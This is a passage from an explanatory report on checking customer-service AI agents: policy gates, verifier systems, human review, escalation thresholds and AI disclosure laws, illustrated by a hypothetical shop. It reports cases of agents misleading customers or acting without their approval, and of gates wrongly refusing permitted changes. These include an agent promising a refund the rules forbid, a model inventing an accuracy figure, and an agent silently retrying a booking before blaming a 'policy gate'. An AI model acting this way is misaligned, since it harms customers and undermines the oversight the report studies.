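A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong condition. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a rule that blocked requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. Yu, Kim and Choi found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

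Larkfield would have to write its headphones rule as either a prohibition or a precondition. The prohibition would block the refund if the record shows that the customer opened the box. The precondition would block the refund until the record shows that the box is still sealed. Ben's order record contains nothing about the box, so the prohibition would let his refund through and the precondition would hold it.

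### What the gates achieved

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the gates on τ²-bench with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They counted violations using a separate set of human-written rules, not the rules the gates enforced.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail changes that broke a rule | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
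| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The gate blocks a forbidden change and returns the rule it would break, so the agent can try again to handle the request properly. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the airline agent's pass^4 (the share of tasks it completes in all of four attempts) rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, a statistically significant increase.

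Most of the refusals were for acting without the customer's explicit yes. The first two rows assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. A stronger agent would probably break fewer rules without the gate, and so would gain less from it.

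The gates enforced only the clauses that the system had turned into rules. The system drew candidates for rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. More than half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses that had no rule.

One rule was also too strict. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers move to a better cabin. The gate blocked both, and a review confirmed at least four wrongful refusals. Because a gate applies its rule the same way every time, a mistake in the rule affects every customer in the same situation until somebody corrects it.

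### Why a gate does not stop a false sentence

Even a perfect gate on the refund tool wouldn't stop the draft reply to Ben, because the draft promises a later refund and doesn't call the tool yet. By the time the gate blocked the refund, Ben would already have paid to post the headphones back. Yu, Kim and Choi state that rules about what an agent may say are outside their system's scope.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove a general version of this point. They call a partial conversation valid if the agent can still finish it without breaking the policy. A first deviation is the message or tool call that makes this impossible. Even a perfect checker, which always recognises a deviation and can block it, keeps every conversation valid only if the system consults it before *every* possible first deviation. A checker that runs only on refund calls is enough only if each first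 deviation is a refund call, so it would miss the one in Ben's conversation, which is a sentence.

A gate could check more of Larkfield's promises if the agent had to make them through tool calls. For example, Larkfield could let the agent offer a return only by calling a tool that creates a return label. The gate would check that call, and software would write the confirmation. For completed actions, software could compare phrases such as "I've refunded" with the payment log before the reply goes out. The model could still make a promise in its own words, so Larkfield would also need a grounding check or a judge to look for such promises.

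### Guiding the conversation from the start

Kang and colleagues also built a system, PolicyGuide, that intervenes before the agent writes. It turns the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the steps in each procedure and the conditions for moving between them. Whenever the customer writes, a second language model, the verifier, finds the first step the agent has not completed and gives the agent an instruction about it. Software records the position in the graph, so neither model has to track it.

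In Ben's case, the graph would lead from his order to the delivery date, then to the product type, and then to whether he has opened the box. His message shows that he has. The verifier would instruct the agent to explain that Larkfield can't refund opened headphones, so the agent would probably never write the faulty draft.

The main tests used GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4 scores. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, uses a language model to check each change just before the agent makes it.

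| Tasks | No safeguard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's large advantage is in telecoms, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do, and verify that it worked. The order of steps matters in 54% of the telecoms requirements, compared with under 5% in the other two policies. In many telecoms tasks, the agent itself also makes few changes, so PolicyGuard has little to check. The gains in retail could be due to chance. A shop with four rules, like Larkfield, should expect a result closer to the one in retail.

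The graph did not help the agent much without the verifier. In a smaller retail test, putting the graph in the agent's prompt reduced pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%, while the full system raised it to 72.5%.

PolicyGuide does not read the agent's draft before it goes out, so the agent can ignore good guidance and make the promise anyway. It also intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can get through. Larkfield could combine PolicyGuide with a strict gate on refunds, which would block the second attempt too.

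### What to send instead

When a check stops a draft, the customer still needs an answer, often best given in a corrected draft. If the checker reports that the promise to Ben contradicts the headphones rule, the agent can write "I'm sorry, but we can't refund headphones once you've opened them." The new draft should go through the same check.

If the second draft fails too, Larkfield can send a fallback, a fixed reply that makes no claim about the disputed point. It might read, "I can't confirm whether we can refund these, so I've passed your question to a colleague." The software should send this only after it has placed the question in a colleague's queue. It should also record when Ben asked, so that he doesn't miss the 30-day deadline while he waits.

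T-Tech's agent has four permitted outcomes: answering, asking a question, leaving the topic and handing over to a person. It hands over when a request needs authority it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when a dispute remains unresolved. It isn't supposed to hand over merely because a question is difficult.

A fallback can do harm if the check that triggers it is faulty. Im tested gates that used a language model to approve each change. In the strictest version, a repeated rejection ended the conversation with a transfer to a person. In one retail conversation, the gate rejected a legitimate change five times because it found no evidence that the order was still pending. The order record included this fact, but it started at character 950, and the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. The customer did not get the change. Across all the conversations, these gates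 did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

When a gate correctly blocks an action, the agent still has to respond sensibly to the customer. In one of the NOMOS tests, a customer had approved a booking, but it failed because of a data error. The agent tried again without telling the customer, and the gate blocked the second attempt because each approval covers only one. The agent then told the customer that an "automated policy gate" had blocked the booking and transferred the conversation to a person, when it could have asked the customer whether to try again.

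### Checks during a phone call

Checking a reply before the customer receives it is harder on the telephone than in chat. A chat customer may not mind waiting several seconds, but callers usually expect an answer within about a second and may think the call has dropped if the silence lasts longer. A voice agent also often starts speaking before the model has finished the reply. Checking the complete reply first delays the start of speech, while a check made during speech may find an error only after the caller has heard it.

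PolicyGuide would be far too slow for this in its tested form. In text simulations, it lengthened the average retail conversation from 35 to 194 seconds. It ran about seven checks per conversation, so each check added roughly 20 seconds. The verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation. Kang and colleagues suggest using smaller verifiers or consulting them less often.

A compiled gate runs in a few millionths of a second. Yu, Kim and Choi compared it with a language model that read the conversation before each change. Task success did not differ significantly, but the average conversation took 74% longer with the language model. Looking up a price in a database is also fast enough to do during a call.

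For its phone line, Larkfield could therefore rely on gates and stored terms and keep the slower checks for commitments. If Ben rang, the agent could say "Let me check that for you" while a grounding check ran on its answer about the refund. Larkfield could check the rest of the call afterwards and write to him to correct any errors, although he might already have acted on them.

### When the policy document is wrong

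All these defences depend on the policy document being correct. If Larkfield decided last month to start refunding opened headphones but nobody updated the document, the agent's promise to Ben would now be right. The database would still insert the old exception, the grounding check would mark the promise as contradicted, the judge would report a violation, and the gate would refuse the refund. Their agreement would look like strong evidence that the agent was wrong, even though all four relied on the same outdated sentence.

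The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If somebody deleted the exception by accident, the refund would pass every check. Stoianov and colleagues warn that a grounding check shows only that a source supports a claim, not that the source is correct or complete. Kang and colleagues note that their workflow graphs may reproduce errors in the policy or add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain.

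To find such errors, a business has to compare the document with something else, and T-Tech used its human staff's replies. One employee had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours, but the checker could not find this rule anywhere. An editor confirmed it and added it to the documents. In the final round, roughly 2,190 staff claims lacked full support. The checker attributed about 580 of them to missing general rules and 480 to missing guidance on service decisions. Most of the rest concerned customer records that were incomplete or that the agent couldn't see. T-Tech estimated that its editors needed about five days to revise the documents.

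Larkfield could make the same comparison with its refunds. If its staff had regularly paid refunds on opened headphones in the past month, either they had been breaking the rule or the document was out of date. Larkfield could not find out which by checking the agent's replies, so it would have to ask whoever sets the returns policy.

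## How much can human supervisors catch?

A human supervisor can catch a wrong reply only if she sees it and checks it properly. Reading every reply takes a large staff, so most businesses have to choose which ones supervisors read.

To compare the options, suppose Larkfield has grown and its agent now sends 100,000 replies a day across about 14,000 conversations, and 1,000 of those replies are wrong. Assume also that reading a reply takes a minute and that each reviewer has six productive hours a day. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that support workers on Taobao actively spent about four minutes on each chat, so taking over a conversation counts as four minutes here.

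| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What gets through | Work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person sends every reply | Any error the person notices | Errors in drafts the person sends without checking | 1,667 hours, 278 people |
| A person approves commitments above $20 | Expensive promises | Small promises, wrong refusals, wrong information | 8 hours, 2 people |
| The agent escalates when it is unsure or the customer asks | Errors in cases the agent recognises as difficult | Errors the agent makes confidently | 93 hours, 16 people |
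| People read a sample afterwards | Repeats of an error they find | The error they find, and most rare ones | 5 hours, 1 person |

The table assumes 500 commitments above $20, one escalation in every ten conversations, and a sample of 300 replies. Larkfield could combine several of these arrangements.

### When a person sends every reply

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American seller of business software. Of these, 1,636 received an assistant that ran on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. Because they received it at different times, the researchers could compare them with colleagues who did not have it yet.

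The assistant raised the number of issues that workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of workers and not significant for the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

With a 15% gain in productivity, 87 people can do the work of 100. Today's models write better drafts and may save more labor, but a business that has a person check every reply still pays most of its staff.

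Workers followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, so they were not simply approving everything. But that share rose over the following months, as fast among the most skilled workers as among the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some workers may have come to rely on the assistant too much because an adequate suggestion was always available.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao in early 2024 with 5,940 support workers who had been in the job for less than a year. Those with an AI assistant sent its suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Unedited use grew steadily over four weeks, while edited use stayed about the same.

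Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of 5. It did not significantly change how often customers came back within three days about the same problem. Among the workers with the best earlier ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These workers also spent longer away in other chats, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that had worked well.

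Neither result shows how many errors the workers stopped. Both studies measured speed, satisfaction and resolution, but neither counted wrong drafts. A worker may also send a suggestion unedited because it is right.

### How many reviewers the work takes

An automatic checker can reduce the load by choosing which replies people read. The checker in the earlier example held 5,750 of 100,000 replies for review. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 95 hours and 50 minutes, so 16 reviewers with six productive hours each would have ten minutes left between them.

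In practice Larkfield would need more people. Customers don't write at an even pace, so drafts would queue at busy times. A reviewer who rejects a draft may also have to take over the conversation. If each of the 800 wrong drafts took four minutes instead of one, the work would rise to 136 hours and the team would need 23 people.

Larkfield can cut the load by improving the checker or by sending people only certain replies.

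| What reaches the reviewers | Replies per day | Reviewers | Errors that never reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the checker holds | 5,750 | 16 | 200 |
| The same, if the checker holds 1% of good replies instead of 5% | 1,790 | 5 | 200 |
| What the checker holds among replies with a commitment | 1,175 | 4 | 280 |
| Every commitment above $20, without a checker | 500 | 2 | 955 |

The last row assumes that large commitments are wrong as often as small ones (9% of the time). The reviewers would then see 45 errors, and 855 wrong commitments of $20 or less would go out. If each of those cost Larkfield the full $20, it would lose $17,100 a day. Larkfield should therefore also cap the total the agent can give away in a day.

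Most of Larkfield's refunds exceed the $20 limit, but software can approve the routine ones from the order record. People can then focus on requests that need judgement, like Ana's for $50 in credit. If the agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund, there is no promise to approve, so no approver will see the conversation unless Larkfield also sends large refusals for review.

When software makes concessions easier to grant, limits on them matter more, even if a person makes the decision. Advisers at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The slower procedure probably discouraged advisers from giving discounts casually.

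### Why reviewers approve wrong drafts

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: people miss problems that the system does not flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to.

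Each of Larkfield's sixteen reviewers would see about 360 drafts a day, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would be right 86% of the time, and would look like the best reviewer if Larkfield judged them by speed.

The quality of the review matters as much as the quality of the checker. Of the day's 1,000 errors, 280 reach customers if the reviewers reject 90% of the wrong drafts they see, and 600 do if they reject half. In both cases, Larkfield could say that a person had approved every doubtful reply it sent. This is the main argument for the view that human review becomes a formality at scale.

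Careful reviewers don't always agree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged the same 60 test cases from an AI application and agreed on 83% of them. But they would have agreed on about 74% by chance, because one verdict made up most of both people's judgments.

Defenders of human review can reply that it works when reviewers see few cases, have the source text beside the draft, and have real power to refuse. The evidence is strongest for making the check easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments showing that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. People also rely on the AI less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

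Larkfield could use both findings. A reviewer who sees only the draft promising Ben a refund has to remember the rule about opened headphones. If the screen shows that rule and Ben's remark that he has been "wearing them all week" next to the draft, she can spot the contradiction in seconds. When Ana's request arrives, the manager could look at the order and enter a suitable credit before seeing the agent's suggestion.

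A reviewer needs more than a button to be able to refuse drafts. If she has to clear 60 an hour and each refusal takes her four minutes, she can't refuse many. Larkfield would have to allow time for refusals and not count them against her. It could also add some drafts it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve, as long as it removed these drafts before they reached a customer.

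Under those conditions, two people who approve large commitments could plausibly catch most of the errors that reach them. Sixteen people who spend a minute on each draft are much less likely to do so. Even good conditions may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output that is usually but not always right, concludes that it is hard to help them meaningfully. A review of more than 100 experiments, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

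### Do agents escalate when they should?

An agent that escalates well would send people only the cases that need them. The decision depends on how likely the agent is to be right and on what an error would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express this as a threshold. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, E the cost of an error, and H the cost of asking a person. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, so the agent should escalate when that exceeds H, which means when:

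p < 1 − H/E

Suppose a colleague's time costs Larkfield $2 per escalation. If a wrong refund on Ben's headphones would cost $60, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 97% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about a parcel would cost $5 in extra work, the agent needs to be only 60% likely to be right to act without escalating.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as deciding whether to approve a loan or predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

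The models' thresholds differed widely. GPT-5 mini acted more than half the time once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5 nano did so only at about 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. When no accuracy was stated, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

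Instructions helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5 mini originally made the right choice 65% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this to 76%, and also letting it reason for longer raised it to 87%. Further training taught another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost and choose correctly in nearly every case. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

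These were not customer-service tasks, and newer models may judge themselves better. But a shop's agent usually has no accuracy figure for the type of question it is answering. Larkfield could supply one by checking past conversations. If its agent had been right on 99% of delivery questions and 88% of warranty questions, Larkfield could send warranty questions to a person even when the agent sounded confident.

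Agents may also fail to notice that they lack information. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), agents handling simulated complaints did better on replacements and disputed charges, where the solution was fairly clear, than on ongoing problems. They did too little to find out what they didn't know. An agent with this weakness is likely to miss some cases it should escalate.

A customer who asks for a person is easier to recognise, and in some places the law requires the business to provide one. The agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) can propose an escalation, but software decides by fixed rules and tracks the customer's requests across messages. This keeps earlier requests from being lost, though badly written rules could still make the customer ask repeatedly.

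To measure escalation, a business has to count both unnecessary hand-overs and missed ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right team had precision (the share of its hand-overs that were justified) and recall (the share of necessary hand-overs that it made) above 90%. Up to one in ten customers who needed a person may therefore not have reached one.

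The business also has to decide what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026) checks whether a hand-over was warranted and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with a person. Telling the customer that a person will be in touch counts as a connection, but giving out a phone number doesn't. Since an agent can promise that a person will be in touch without contacting anybody, Larkfield should look for the request in the manager's queue.

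### What happens when a person takes over

Wang and colleagues describe a trial on Taobao in August 2024 that involved 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled some of the standard requests for 302 of the workers, who supervised it while answering other customers themselves. Monitoring software alerted them when the agent couldn't handle a request or the customer was getting frustrated. They could also take over at any time.

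People took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it started. The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a person had handled throughout.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
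| The supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (not significant at the usual 5% level) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

(The lengths convert the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages. Wang and colleagues quote the raw estimates, which gives 64.6% instead of 48% for the last row.)

Workers rescued the technical cases fairly well but did poorly with frustrated customers. In those chats, they wrote about nine messages after taking over, compared with about ten in the others, and did less to find information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of recovery because the alert came late in the conversation. Pay may also have contributed, since the workers' quality bonus did not apply to these chats.

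The comparison may exaggerate the harm from late takeovers. The researchers matched chats by issue, customer and worker, but they couldn't know which customers in the human-only group would have become frustrated with an AI agent. Some of the frustrated customers may have been hard to please whoever answered. Still, supervisors who chose to step in did so earlier and got better results, which is a reason to let them act without waiting for an alert.

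The trial also found that supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points in the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they switched between customers less often. A business that judged supervision only by the agent's chats would miss this benefit.

### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a common example of a business that replaced support staff with AI and then changed its mind. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always choose to deal with a person, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered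 Customer Service* reports.

However, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first", and Customer Experience Dive reported that the assistant still handled two-thirds of customer inquiries. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that headlines about a retreat were wrong. He has since described human help as a "VIP experience", with AI answering the easy questions. He plans to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term. By early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

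Klarna therefore made people easier to reach while giving more work to AI. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. These results are hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's remark about quality, unless the problems were in the harder cases. None of these figures measures how often the assistant gave customers wrong information.

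### Finding and correcting errors afterwards

Some wrong replies will get past every check, and a business can look for them by reading a sample of conversations. In the earlier example, the checker lets 200 errors through among 94,250 replies. If Larkfield reads 300 of those replies at random each day, it will find fewer than one error a day on average. If it reads 300 replies that contain commitments, it will find about six. (It still needs some random samples to measure its overall error rate.)

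Someone also has to act on what reviewers find in the sample. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers could review only a small share of their workers' conversations. They often pointed out a weak figure, such as slow handling time, without explaining how to do better. The equivalent for an AI agent would be recording an error rate without looking for the cause.

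Suppose a reviewer at Larkfield finds on 10 June that the agent has told a customer she can return opened headphones. According to the records, somebody accidentally deleted the exception for opened headphones from the policy document on 2 June. Larkfield first sends all questions about headphone returns to staff instead of the agent. It then looks for everyone else who has received the wrong answer since 2 June.

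Searching for the exact sentence won't find every case, because the model words its answers differently each time. Larkfield can instead pull every conversation with a customer who ordered or asked about headphones and have an LLM judge pick out the likely cases for a person to read. False alarms do less harm in this search than in checks made before a reply goes out, because no customer is waiting. Larkfield can only do this if it has kept the conversations and a record of which version of the policy document the agent used for each reply.

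What Larkfield owes each customer depends on what the agent said and what the customer did next.

| The agent's error | The customer's situation | What Larkfield should do |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a refund that the rules don't allow | She bought the headphones or posted them back because of it | Honour the promise |
| Promised a refund that the rules don't allow | She hasn't acted on it yet | Correct it at once, or honour it as a courtesy |
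| Refused a refund that the rules allow | She gave up | Offer the refund, even if the 30 days have passed since |

If 40 customers received the promise and the headphones cost $60, refunding all of them would cost at most $2,400. That may be cheaper than arguing over each case. Larkfield should write to each customer, since some might miss a public post like the one from Cursor's founder. The message should state what the agent got wrong, what the rule is, and what the customer can do now.

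Larkfield then restores the missing exception, checks its website and staff templates for the same mistake, and asks the agent Ben's question in several wordings. It reruns those questions whenever it changes the document or the model. It also adds a note to each affected customer's record, because the agent may otherwise read its old answer in the conversation history and repeat it.

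## What supervision and disclosure do laws and regulators require?

Most rules written for customer-facing agents require a business to tell customers they are dealing with AI, or to let them reach a person. Very few require anyone to check an answer before the customer reads it. Wrong answers mostly fall under older laws against misleading customers, which apply whether a person or a program wrote the message.

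### Telling customers they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells or runs it under its own name. If Larkfield sold to European customers, the duty would fall on its supplier if it bought its agent ready-made, and probably on Larkfield if it built the agent on another company's language model.

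The provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is AI. A cartoon robot called ShopBot might meet this test, but an email signed "Sam", like the one from Cursor's bot, would not. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change when this duty starts. It gave makers of existing systems until December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and it postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

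The United States has no general federal law requiring businesses to disclose their use of bots. California has had a narrow one since 2018, summarised in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user intends to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would be hard to convict a shop that only gave its agent a friendly human name. Most newer laws don't require proof of intent.

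| Rule | Whom it binds | Start | When the customer must be told | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | August 2026 | Always, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| Utah's AI law | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | May 2024 | When the customer clearly asks | $2,500 per violation |
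| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | September 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | Set by the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| California's AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 | When a reasonable person is likely to be misled | $5,000, then $10,000 per further violation |
| New York City's proposal | Any company doing business in the city | Not yet adopted | At the start of the conversation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |

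In Utah, an ordinary shop has to tell a customer that she is writing to an AI only if she asks. New York City's proposed rules would require disclosure even if she doesn't ask, and they would also cover telephone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

AB 1609 also forbids a large business to represent its chatbot as human. The ban doesn't mention intent, so a model that introduced itself as Sophie could put its principal in breach even if nobody had told it to. (A separate California law signed this year, SB 1050, requires a disclosure in advertisements that prominently feature an AI performer, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains.)

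### Reaching a person

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires large businesses to let customers ask for a person through a simple command, menu choice or spoken request.

Larkfield is far too small to be covered, but suppose Ana lives in California and bought her speaker from a national chain. If she types "agent" into the chat at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the chain must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she reaches someone, the chain must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

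The exceptions are long:

- The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- The law does not cover services that customers use without paying, including free versions of paid ones.
- Telephone and water services are exempt if they follow the state's own utility rules, and so are credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and lines reserved for staff or other businesses.
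- A business does not have to open a telephone line or any other channel it did not already offer.
- Emergencies, outages and other events beyond a business's control excuse a failure.

Pharmacies may return a call within one business hour instead. Any business also meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so Ana could not sue under it.

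The duty applies only during the business's normal customer service hours. A shop that uses an AI agent overnight because its staff have gone home, as the British shop with the invented discount did, would not have to provide a person during those hours. The person who answers also need not have the power to approve a refund, because the law's definition of a customer service agent covers any employee or contractor who provides service or support.

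Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, first wanted a five-minute limit. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech, and he settled on 15 minutes. An earlier version would also have required businesses to set up a complaints process for customers who could not reach anyone. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that legislators removed that requirement.

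New York City published its own proposal on 20 October 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the mayor's administration called it the first of its kind in the country. California's law was already three weeks old, but the city's draft goes further in some respects. It covers companies of any size and treats irrelevant or incorrect answers as part of the problem. It applies wherever technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating.

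The draft does not give customers an absolute right to reach a person. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant, reports that the city would presume a business breaks the rule if its automated system offers no route to a person, but the business could try to prove otherwise. The accepted route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form or a message with a promised reply time. The city held a hearing on 19 November and plans a transition period after adoption.

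European customers have a right to deal with a person in some situations. Since June 2026, consumers buying a loan or an insurance policy online have been able to insist on a human if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. This right applies before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterward. The EU's data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made by software alone, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A refused loan can qualify, but a refused refund on an $80 speaker probably can't.

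China's rules, which date from February 2026, place the duty on shopping platforms, and it begins later in a dispute. If AI alone has handled a complaint and the complainant asks for human intervention, the platform must review the complaint manually, according to Marketing-Interactive's *China unveils guidelines targeting AI livestreaming and unfair eCommerce practices*. The rules also protect merchants who complain to platforms, so Larkfield could request a manual review if a Chinese platform's AI wrongly decided a dispute in a buyer's favor.

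PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the hand-over from AI to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk's pricing change may matter because a business that pays for both the AI and a person to handle the same conversation has a reason to make the person hard to reach.

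### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's human oversight duty applies only to systems it classes as high-risk. Apart from safety parts in regulated products, these are uses on a fixed list, such as hiring, school admissions and policing. Two of the listed uses concern private finance:

- judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance

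Most customer service agents fall outside the list because it does not include answering questions about deliveries, quoting a price or paying a refund. The list is meant for decisions that could seriously affect a person's health, safety or basic rights. EU consumer law already covers misleading statements about goods.

Whether an agent falls into the category depends more on what it does than on who runs it. A bank's agent that explains loan terms is outside the category, but it enters the category when it scores the applicant. Larkfield's agent would also enter it if it assessed Ana's credit to decide whether she could pay for her speaker in instalments. An agent that prices car insurance stays outside, because the only types of insurance on the list are life and health. An agent that only collects papers for a human assessor may also stay outside, since the Act exempts some preparatory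 tasks, but this exemption doesn't apply if the agent profiles the applicant.

Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. The business that uses the system must assign this supervision to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. These supervisors should also be aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough for them to resist it. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

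Even then, a person won't have to approve each answer. The Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain kinds of biometric identification. A lender could comply by having trained staff monitor its agent and step in when needed, though a wrong statement could still reach an applicant before they do.

### Brokers and their records

US brokerage firms come closest to having a duty to check an AI agent's work beforehand. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct what happened. The report says firms should consider where to keep a person involved, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them.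 It creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules apply to a chatbot's messages as they do to an employee's.

Those rules prohibit false, exaggerated or misleading statements. If a firm sends the same written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm has to supervise but can usually review afterwards.

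If a broker's AI agent gives 500 customers the same stored paragraph promoting a fund within a month, a supervisor must approve that paragraph first. If the agent instead writes a different answer about the fund to each of the 500 customers, the firm can probably treat the answers as correspondence and review a sample later. Prior approval therefore applies to the text that is easiest to control, but mostly not to the sentences a model generates during a conversation.

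Brokers must also keep their business communications for at least three years, so a firm that discovers its agent has been misquoting a fee can find the customers who received the wrong figure. Larkfield would need similar records to trace everyone it had misinformed about headphones, but no equivalent rule requires an ordinary shop to keep them. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks its rules.

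### What consumer regulators can do

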